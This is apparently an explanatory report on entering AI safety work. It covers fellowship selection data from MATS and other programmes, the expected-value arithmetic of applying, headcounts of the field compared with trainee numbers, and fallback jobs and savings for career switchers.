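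High scorers on the CodeSignal test were more likely to get into three earlier MATS cohorts. But *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports almost no link between admitted fellows' scores and mentors' later ratings, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. Mentors rated only admitted fellows, and admission already favoured high scorers, so the test may still be useful for screening out people who can't program. MATS kept a three-to-five-hour coding assessment for winter 2027.

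A research task shows how someone approaches a question without a known answer. Astra gave yeedrag a topic and five hours to form hypotheses, run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation. Applicants can easily fail by planning too much, because they may have nothing finished to present. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda has asked applicants to his MATS stream for about 12 hours of research, according to an older MATS guide.

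In summer 2026, other MATS mentors used a shorter exercise in which applicants assessed an imaginary research direction. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that mentors ranked 47% of the applicants with the top grade and 12% of those with the lowest. They ranked only three of the 24 applicants whom MATS marked as cheating with AI, although those 24 scored as well on average as the top group.

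Interviewers check whether applicants can explain and defend their ideas. ERA gave yeedrag 30 seconds to think about a question and five minutes to record an answer, then held an hour-long interview with abstract questions about AI risk. For Astra, a Google DeepMind researcher set a short coding problem. yeedrag ran out of time on the code but explained the solution aloud. The researcher then asked about a research proposal in the application, which yeedrag had half forgotten. Spending ten minutes rereading the application the night before would have helped.

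Employers use most of the same stages, often with more interviews. Some add a trial of a few days or weeks working with the team. This can show whether a candidate finishes things, accepts criticism and asks for help early enough. A candidate can fail by working silently on the wrong problem until the last day. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* includes a paid work test. Job candidates can reasonably ask whether a long trial is paid and whether they can do it in the evenings.

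### Writing the form and choosing mentors

The learner who tested whether a model gives in to professors could use her result to apply for a fellowship. She could write that the model gave up correct answers nine percentage points more often when the user claimed to be a professor, that such a model would be a poor check on human work, and which experiment she wants to do next. This would be better than writing that she is passionate about AI safety and has strong Python skills, which most other applicants could also say. It takes fewer than 100 words and gives an interviewer something to ask about.

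Jacob preferred clear explanations of how a risk could lead to harm. He also looked for evidence of commitment, such as a Saturday reading group or time off work to study. Applicants who repeated their CV when asked about their strengths wasted the space.

Applicants should write the answers themselves. Jacob says that AI-written applications consistently did worse because they sounded alike and used similar reasoning. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* bans language models from every part of the application unless a particular task allows them. The ban is awkward because MATS has used a language model to grade applications, but breaking it can lead to disqualification. In *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, a detector flagged at least one answer from 37% of applicants. On the question with the most answers, mentors ranked 5.1% of people with flagged text and 9.7% of those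 whose text looked human. Detectors make mistakes, especially with people who use AI to correct their English, and weaker applicants may use AI more.

Applying to several mentors seems sensible. *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* gives these results for people at the mentor stage:

| Streams applied to | Share ranked by a mentor | Average central score |
|---|---|---|
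| 1–2 | 5.5% | 1.29 |
| 3–5 | 18.7% | 1.37 |
| 6–10 | 17.5% | 2.07 |
| 11–15 | 26.8% | 2.32 |
| 16–20 | 29.5% | 2.67 |
| More than 20 | 23.2% | 2.51 |

The analysts attribute most of the pattern to stronger applicants applying more widely. That doesn't explain the first jump, because people who chose three to five streams had almost the same average score as those who chose one or two. In the analysts' own regression, the number of streams also has a larger coefficient than the score. People with only one or two suitable streams may differ in other ways, but the figures give little support for applying only to a favourite mentor.

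Once applicants have chosen about five streams, their time is better spent writing good answers than adding more streams. Interpretability mentors valued mathematics and research skills most, while mentors working on control and oversight valued software engineering and soft skills. An applicant can use this difference to decide which project to describe first. In *Stream–applicant matching*, 37% of people who accepted a place went to their first choice and 61% to one of their top three. Many of the others joined a stream further down their list, so applicants should rank only mentors they would be willing to work with.

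### Is an application worth the time?

In Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, the organisers treat an application as a bet:

Expected value = chance of admission × (stipend and expenses + other benefits − income forgone) − cost of applying + £10

The other benefits include mentoring, contacts and any good the fellow does. The £10 is for what people learn by applying. Pivotal gives the example of a student who thinks she has a 2% chance, values the other benefits at £8,000 and would otherwise earn £3,000. She spends four hours on the application and values her time at £20 an hour:

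0.02 × (7,500 + 8,000 − 3,000) − 80 + 10 = £180

A professional with a 10% chance gives up £16,000 and values the other benefits at £10,000. He needs three hours, at £60 each:

0.10 × (7,500 + 10,000 − 16,000) − 180 + 10 = −£20

If he finishes in two hours, the result is a gain of £40. Pivotal later shortened its form so that most people need under an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor.

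The benefits are a guess, and the professional's answer depends almost entirely on them:

| Guessed value of other benefits | Student | Professional, three hours |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | £20 | −£1,020 |
| £5,000 | £120 | −£520 |
| £10,000 | £220 | −£20 |
| £20,000 | £420 | £980 |

The student should apply whichever guess she uses. The professional's larger losses are misleading because he can decline an offer. If the fellowship would leave him worse off, he loses only £170 by applying. He might also learn enough during selection to make a better guess.

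Pivotal says that people who care deeply about AI safety might value their contribution at tens of thousands of pounds. That figure is too high if someone nearly as good would otherwise take the place, as *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* points out.

A discouraged applicant raised several objections in the comments. People looking for work may be giving up another application, rather than free time, to apply, and that other application could have better odds and teach them more. The job they would otherwise take may offer contacts and do some good. Repeated rejection is also demoralising.

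Pivotal agreed that applicants should subtract the benefits of the alternative job. It thought the value of information was usually too small to matter, and said people could account for the other drawbacks in how they value their time. Someone who enjoys applying might use £5 an hour, while someone who hates it might use £200. At £200 an hour, the student's £180 becomes a loss of £540. The reply works arithmetically, but it makes the result depend on another guess, the value of an hour.

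The commenter also suspected that a few applicants have a good chance and most have almost none. Suppose a tenth of Pivotal's applicants each have a 30% chance. For the overall average to be 3.5%, the rest must average about 0.6%, at which the student would roughly break even. Pivotal's organisers say they can't tell applicants their chances, and suggest checking whether past fellows had similar backgrounds.

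Pivotal guessed that fellowship acceptance rates had been fairly constant for two years because programmes had grown with demand. Pivotal itself grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. But over a longer period, the acceptance rate at MATS fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*.

Applicants can leave some decisions until later, so it makes sense to spend little time at first and more after each success. *Don't think, just apply (usually)* points out that a first form often takes 30 to 120 minutes, so deciding whether to apply can take longer than filling it in. In summer 2026, the average MATS applicant's chance of an offer was about 6% at the start, 16% on reaching mentor review and 24% once a mentor took the application further.

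### Ten applications at 5% each

Ten applications with a 5% chance each would give someone a 40% chance of at least one offer (1 − 0.95¹⁰) if the results were independent. They aren't, because the ten selectors see much the same CV, references and ideas. A project explanation that confuses one selector will probably confuse the others.

For example, an applicant might not know whether she is strong enough to have a 20% chance at each programme or has no chance at any. If she thinks she has a 25% probability of being strong enough, each application still has a 5% chance on average, but her chance of at least one offer is now only 22%. More applications can never raise it above 25%, whereas a better project or reference might.

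*Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* applies similar reasoning to Alice, a software engineer who stops work for up to six months to look for a safety job. If she fails, she has spent $25,000. Her search breaks even at a certain chance of success per application, and that chance is the same however long her savings last. If her own chance is lower, a longer search increases her expected loss unless she also improves. Applying while still employed avoids most of this risk.

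### Deadlines, visas and competing offers

The winter 2027 application form for MATS was open for less than three weeks, from 18 August to 6 September. Offers went out in November for a start on 19 January. Applicants therefore need a current CV and two willing referees before a round opens. Referees don't need to write a letter, because MATS emails them its own questions, and only if the application progresses. They should know when to expect that email.

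MATS can arrange J-1 visas for people who go to Berkeley, but offers no visa support for London. It says it can probably find a London place for someone who can't get a US visa, but this helps only people who can already work in Britain. J-1 visa holders can't participate part-time. Even a prompt offer may leave only two months to resign, get a visa and move, so it helps applicants with a notice period to count back from the start date.

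Programmes rarely make offers at the same time. One applicant, yeedrag, had to drop LASR's final interview after accepting a place at Astra. Someone with an early offer can ask for more time and tell the other programmes about the deadline, because some may be able to bring an interview forward.

### Rejections without feedback

Critics complain that many programmes send everyone the same rejection letter. Someone who just missed a place should probably apply again, while someone new to the subject may need a course first. Advising both to try again helps neither much, and recommending an introductory course can insult a finalist.

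Organisers reply that running a selection is already a lot of work. If MATS had spent ten minutes on each of the 2,077 people who didn't get an offer in summer 2026, the feedback would have taken 346 hours, or almost nine working weeks. Giving feedback only to the 678 who reached mentor review would have taken about three weeks. Feedback can also create legal risks in some countries if a comment suggests unlawful discrimination.

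Organizations can give applicants some feedback with less work than writing individual comments. ML4Good, which runs short courses, has seven versions of its rejection letter for applicants in different situations. Jacob published a single list of the most common problems for everyone. Applicants don't learn exactly what went wrong from either approach, but they can compare their own answers with Jacob's list.

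Some harm to applicants is easier to avoid. yeedrag reports that the Center for Human-Compatible AI mistakenly invited everyone to its second stage, rejected many of them an hour later, and sent another rejection the following week. MARS sent a rejection email that revealed who else had failed. SPAR rejected yeedrag even though two mentors were interested, then reversed the decision after the mentors got in touch. Politely asking the program about a decision is worthwhile when it contradicts what a mentor has said.

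### Reading a rejection and changing approach

A late rejection is weak evidence about a person's ability. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares applications from three cohorts with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. Information in the applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in ratings, in samples of 55 to 67 people. Choosing between good candidates therefore involves a lot of luck. Early rejections are more informative, because mentors almost never ranked people with the lowest central scores.

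Selectors also disagree. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that 14 people who had trained with Neel Nanda failed the central screen, yet mentors ranked eight of them. Nanda has his own selection process, so some of the eight may owe their ranking to him.

The stage at which rejections come matters more than how many there are. Someone with a 5% chance at each of five programmes would get no offers 77% of the time, even if the results were independent. But about 36% of MATS applicants reached mentor review, and if all five programmes were equally selective up to that stage, an average applicant would fail to reach it at any of them about 10% of the time. Five early rejections are therefore a good reason to pause and ask someone in the field to read the application form.

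An applicant who fails a coding test needs practice with that kind of test. One who repeatedly fails research tasks may benefit from doing another replication and asking an experienced researcher to criticise it. Someone who keeps reaching the final interview may only need to apply more times, and can ask the interviewer about other programmes or jobs.

MATS now runs three fellowships a year, so people can reapply within months. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of newcomers. People who came close or have since improved are probably more likely to return, so the figures don't show that sending the same application twice helps. After several early rejections, replicating a paper is probably a better use of time than applying again. The 60 hours that yeedrag spent on seven applications would be enough to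 do it.

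## How many people the field employs and how many it trains

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the most detailed public count, estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in September 2025. Of these, an estimated 600 did technical work and 500 did non-technical work such as policy research and advocacy. The estimates for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

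### How McAleese made the count

McAleese listed the AI safety organisations he could find, noted when each one opened or closed, and estimated its safety staff from public information. He then added up the estimates for the organisations active in each year from 2010 to 2025. The curve he fitted to the technical staff totals rises by 21% a year. For non-technical staff he fitted a straight line and reports growth of about 30% a year, although the percentage growth of a straight line falls over time because it adds the same number of people every year.

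The totals for the early years are too high because the method gives every organisation its present size from the year it opened. They therefore include 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, although AI Impacts thought it had only three or four at the end of 2016. When a reader recalled at most 30 people in the whole field in 2015, McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 was too high. Because the field started smaller than these totals suggest, its long-run growth was probably faster than 21% a year.

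Recent growth is uncertain too. A rise from 300 technical staff in 2022 to 600 in 2025 is growth of 26% a year, but some of the organisations McAleese added in 2025 already existed in 2022. Adding up the 2025 entries for every organisation that existed in 2022 gives 386 technical staff for 2022, which lowers the growth rate to 16% a year. The figure of 386 is probably too high for the same reason as the early totals, so the true rate may lie between 16% and 26%.

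McAleese's counts for the company teams look too low. He lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, while Olson counted roughly 373 at these three companies and xAI. McAleese says he included only teams that work full-time on safety and may have underestimated their size. Replacing his 85 with Olson's 373 would raise the technical total to about 890, though Olson's count may be too high. Another reader noticed that McAleese had always revised his counts for past years upward, and suggested that the true number could be 50% to 100% higher than his present count, or 900 to 1,200 technical staff.

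The list also omits much academic work. It has about 15 university groups with roughly 130 FTEs, just over a fifth of the technical total. But *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that the universities it studied published the equivalent of 438 papers on safety and reliability between January 2020 and March 2025, compared with 255 from the companies. These figures credit each institution only for its share of a paper's authors. Many of the academics who write such papers also work on other subjects and would not describe their groups as AI safety organisations.

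The count also leaves out almost everyone in explainable AI, apart from some interpretability researchers. It would not include a bank's model validator, for example, or a lecturer who tests explanations on doctors.

The totals also contain small errors, though these matter much less than the people missing from the count. The technical table gives a total of 645, but its rows add up to 629, or 604 without the organisations that have closed. The text gives 49 non-technical organisations with 500 staff, while the table gives 45 with 489.

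### What publications add

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of writing on hiring in the field up to late April, lists a reasonably reliable 2026 headcount as still missing. Adding one year of growth to McAleese's figures gives nearly 1,400 people, but this is a projection and has all the weaknesses of the original count.

Publications are another measure of growth. *Whose Safety?* used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts. It found 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Most of the growth came after 2023, when the number rose from 160 to 580 in a single year. The paper's definition of safety covers highly capable systems and puts explainable AI and ordinary robustness research in a separate category.

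ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* covers a much broader range of research. ETO, a data project at Georgetown University, trained a model to find articles on AI safety, security and related concerns. ETO estimates that researchers released about 45,000 of them between 2018 and 2023, about 2% of all AI research.

The growth rates in this table are calculated from each source's first and last years:

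| Source | What it counts | Period | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Technical staff at listed organisations | 2022–2025 | 26% |
| *Whose Safety?* | Safety papers at ten conferences, narrow definition | 2020–2025 | 107% |
| ETO | Safety articles, broad definition | 2018–2023 | 33% |

The number of papers can grow much faster than the number of jobs. Someone with a university post can switch to safety research without creating a vacancy, and the ten conferences accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. Job seekers can conclude that many people now do safety research without working for a safety organisation.

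Conference papers are also a poor guide to what those organisations need. In *Whose Safety?*, interpretability, red-teaming and training methods for alignment account for 72% of safety papers, while control, deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk together account for only 28 of 2,182 papers. Yet METR, Apollo, Redwood and the AI Security Institute, which do a lot of this work, employ 110 of the technical staff on McAleese's list.

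ETO's *AI safety* records 11,829 English-language articles with American authors and 6,772 with Chinese authors between 2019 and 2024. Yearly output grew by 66% in the United States and 365% in China over that period. However, McAleese's technical list has only one group in China.

### Posts and trainees

If technical staff grow by 21% from 600 and non-technical staff by 30% from 500, the field gains 126 technical and 150 non-technical posts in a year, for a total of 276. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, which is seven to nine for every new post.

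This comparison makes job prospects look worse than they are. The 276 posts are a net increase, so they don't include jobs that open up when somebody leaves. The count also misses many existing employers, which are probably growing as well. Some fellows take several programmes and may be counted more than once, while others return to a degree or already have a job.

Nobody has measured how much each of these matters, but rough assumptions show how far they could change the result. The right-hand column below is based on four assumptions: there are twice as many technical staff as McAleese counted, 15% of all staff leave each year, the average fellow completes 1.5 programmes, and a third of fellows aren't looking for a job.

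| | Simple comparison | Generous assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Net new posts | 276 | 402 |
| Posts that people leave | Not counted | 255 |
| Total openings | 276 | 657 |
| Fellows looking for a job | 2,250 | 1,000 |
| Fellows per opening | 8.2 | 1.5 |

Even by the generous estimate, there are too few jobs for the fellows, who also have to compete with experienced engineers and academics. Many of the posts are too senior for someone who has just finished a fellowship. If only half of the 657 openings were suitable, there would be three fellows for each of those.

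These estimates are also hard to reconcile with MATS's claim that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. If 80% of 2,250 fellows found such jobs, the field would gain 1,800 people in one year, more than McAleese counted in total. The headcount may be far too low, some fellows may be counted more than once, or other programmes may place a far smaller share of their fellows than MATS does. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* considers the last explanation likely, particularly for short or remote programmes.

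Some of the new posts exist to train more people. MATS, Constellation, Apart and LISA, which run training programmes or shared offices, account for 78 of the technical staff on the 2025 list. MATS planned to fill more than 40 roles within a year and double its team, according to *Recruiting Lead*, the advertisement for its first dedicated recruiter. If programmes grow faster than the employers they supply, their fellows will find it harder to get research posts.

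A fellowship can still be worth taking for the training and contacts, but applicants should expect another competitive search afterwards and have a plan in case it fails.

### Why jobs stay open while good candidates get rejected

Many organisations are hiring, yet the field remains hard to enter, a puzzle Ryan Kidd of MATS discusses in Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. The usual explanation is a shortage of people who can supervise juniors, which employers told MATS about in late 2025. An organisation whose two senior researchers can each supervise three juniors has to find another supervisor before it can hire a seventh, even if a donation would pay for five more.

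According to MATS Research, some large organisations had enough people to supervise new staff, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring. An applicant they rejected may have been good enough, and the vacancy may reappear when the next budget begins.

Training programmes also produce too high a proportion of researchers. Most fellowships select and train people for research, but employers also need people to run organisations, protect models and decide which projects to fund. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate that there are only 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide, who together give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Senior operations staff are also scarce. Employers say they mostly find junior candidates who care about AI risk or experienced managers who don't.

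For computer scientists, the gap between vacancies and training may be largest in security. The same review cites an analysis in which nearly half the frontier-company vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board required information security skills. Very few programmes train people for this work. Demand may change quickly as AI systems get better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities, so the figure is more useful to someone who already has these skills than to someone who would need three years to acquire them.

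Cautious hiring is another reason. Employers who rely on recommendations can miss a strong candidate whom nobody in the field knows. Fellowships can be cautious too. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many admit fewer people than they have room for, even though acceptance rates are often below 3%. Selectors may be right that the remaining applicants aren't ready, but with thousands of forms and little time for each, they probably also reject some people who would have done well.

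Several inexpensive changes could show how many good candidates the field is losing. Programmes could send applicants who narrowly missed a place straight to another programme's second round, or share a database of them with employers. Some people MATS interviewed proposed four-week trials, which would let organisations assess four or five times as many candidates, though each would finish less research. Others wanted mentors to rate every fellow on the same qualities, such as independence and judgement. If many previously rejected candidates then did well, excessive caution would be a large part of the problem, but if most needed constant help, the shortage of supervisors would be the better explanation.

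It can be hard to tell whether field-builders are scarce or employers are searching too narrowly. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* claims that there are almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside the AI safety community. One reader objected that the environmental, labour and public health movements employ tens of thousands of people who build organisations, and that the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, has done this for 130 years. The review's author replied that such people exist but that employers have no obvious place to find them. That seems a good reason for employers to look harder, although someone from another movement would still need time to learn which AI safety projects are worth supporting.

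Most of these explanations rely on what a few organisations say. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, written by someone who had been around the field for four months, acknowledges that much of its review depends on MATS and on grantmakers at Coefficient Giving. It found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders, for instance, despite Kidd's argument that the field undervalues them. The shortage of supervisors has better support, because BlueDot also heard about it from employers.

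### Should career advisers encourage more people to switch?

Encouraging more professionals to leave their jobs could do more harm than good if the field already rejects people it has trained. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated*, an essay from October 2025, makes this argument through the example of Alice, the software engineer who stops work for up to six months. Organisations such as 80,000 Hours encourage career changes but don't bear the losses when those changes fail. They also lack good data on how often people succeed and how widely candidates differ in ability. Without those data, neither Alice nor her adviser can tell whether the field benefits when one more person tries to join it.

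How much an additional applicant adds depends partly on how much better the best candidate is than the others. Suppose several people apply for one job, the value of their work follows an exponential distribution with an average of $100,000 a year, and the employer always picks the best person. The second applicant then raises the expected value of the hire by $50,000 a year, the third by about $33,000, and the *n*th by $100,000 divided by *n*.

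Each failed attempt also costs the public, mainly in donations that someone like Alice would otherwise have made. In the essay's model, another applicant like her is worth having only if they add at least $18,000 a year. In the example, the fifth applicant adds $20,000 and the sixth about $16,700, so five are enough. But Alice has little reason to stop there, because one more application costs her only about $690.

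A much larger pool of applicants makes sense if a few people are many times better than everyone else, since the next applicant might be one of them. Even then, too many people may apply. In one version of the essay's model with such people, the best number of applicants is about 11,600, but individuals have an incentive to keep applying until there are more than 178,000.

These figures illustrate the incentives and are not forecasts. The model assumes that employers can identify the best candidate perfectly, which the evidence on selection contradicts. It also treats the number of jobs as fixed, although an experienced manager can make room for several juniors. According to the essay, founders need a different model, and the problem is probably milder early in a career, when people give up less to try. Most applicants also don't resign before applying, so they lose much less than Alice if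 they fail. The essay links to a calculator, but a reader found that its headline results did not change with the inputs, which the author accepted was a bug.

Another reader donates only to animal welfare but thought AI safety would better match their skills. Switching to AI safety work would mean donating less to animal welfare, and no formula can determine how to value the two. The essay's author agreed that people will value such outcomes differently, and suggested asking who else would do the work.

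The field is still tiny. In the discussion of his headcount, McAleese compared it with the Human Genome Project, which he said had about 3,000 researchers, a figure he got from ChatGPT. One of his readers thought that having too few people would be much worse than having too many, given how little time there may be. This is a strong argument for spending more on the field, but a weaker one for telling every interested programmer to quit their job, because the field can be too small for its task and still have more beginners than it can supervise.

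Career advisers could therefore keep encouraging people but be more specific about whom the field needs. An experienced manager or security engineer should get different advice from a recent graduate who wants to do interpretability. Advisers could also track everyone for two years after advising them and publish how many found safety jobs, how long it took and what the others did instead.

Until somebody publishes such figures, readers will mostly find individual stories. In *An AI safety career switch postmortem*, a software developer with a first-class philosophy degree from Oxford examines his failed attempt to switch. He advises others considering the move to look for a survey of many people rather than rely on his experience.

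### Fallback plans that keep skills useful

Machine learning engineers have many more places to apply outside AI safety than within it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identified about 1.6 million American job advertisements posted between January 2010 and February 2026 for people who develop AI systems. That is an average of about 100,000 a year, compared with the 276 net new safety posts estimated above. The two figures measure different things, since an advertisement may not lead to a hire.

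A good fallback pays the bills and leaves the person better prepared for another attempt:

| Fallback | Skills it develops | Safety work it could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineering | Attacking and defending real systems | Red-teaming, protecting model weights |
| Machine learning engineering | Training and debugging large models | Research engineering on a safety team |
| Model validation | Finding faults in other people's models | Evaluation, auditing |
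| Part-time research beside another job | Designing experiments, writing papers | A fellowship or research post |

Machine learning engineering is the easiest fallback for many computer scientists, but someone who wants to reduce the risks from AI may not want to spend three years making frontier models more capable. Jobs in hospital software or fraud detection can teach many of the same engineering skills without contributing to those models.

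A model validator who tests a bank's language models gets practice with problems that safety evaluators face, such as deciding whether a test measures what it is supposed to. Security engineers also get relevant practice, and some may be able to contribute to AI safety from an ordinary security team.

Part-time research works best when the project is small and has a regular deadline. An engineer could spend five hours a week testing small open models and discuss the results with a mentor once a month. That is about 250 hours a year, enough for several replications or one careful original study.

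### How much to save before leaving a job

*Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* recommends applying for a career-transition grant and a few jobs before resigning. A refusal from a funder that knows the field is evidence against resigning. One refusal could be bad luck, but several refusals and no interviews would be a good reason to wait.

People who still want to leave need enough money for two searches, because the first may fail:

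Savings needed = monthly spending × (months for the safety search + months to find an ordinary job) + emergency fund

For example, an engineer who spends $4,000 a month might allow six months for the safety search and four more to find an ordinary job. She needs $46,000 to cover those ten months and a $6,000 emergency fund. Her monthly spending should include any support she gives her family, and health insurance if her employer pays for it now.

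She can also use the formula to decide when to change course. Once her savings fall to $22,000, she has only the emergency fund and four months of spending left, so she should start applying for ordinary jobs immediately. She can keep applying for safety jobs, but shouldn't use the remaining money to extend the first search.

Under this rule, if Alice needs four months to find an ordinary job, her six months of savings allow only two months for the safety search, even with no emergency fund. Many selection processes take longer than that. The winter 2027 round of MATS took five months from the opening of applications to the start of the fellowship, so someone who resigned when applications opened would have spent most of six months' savings before receiving a stipend. Anyone who can't combine the search with a job might ask their employer for unpaid leave or shorter hours before resigning.
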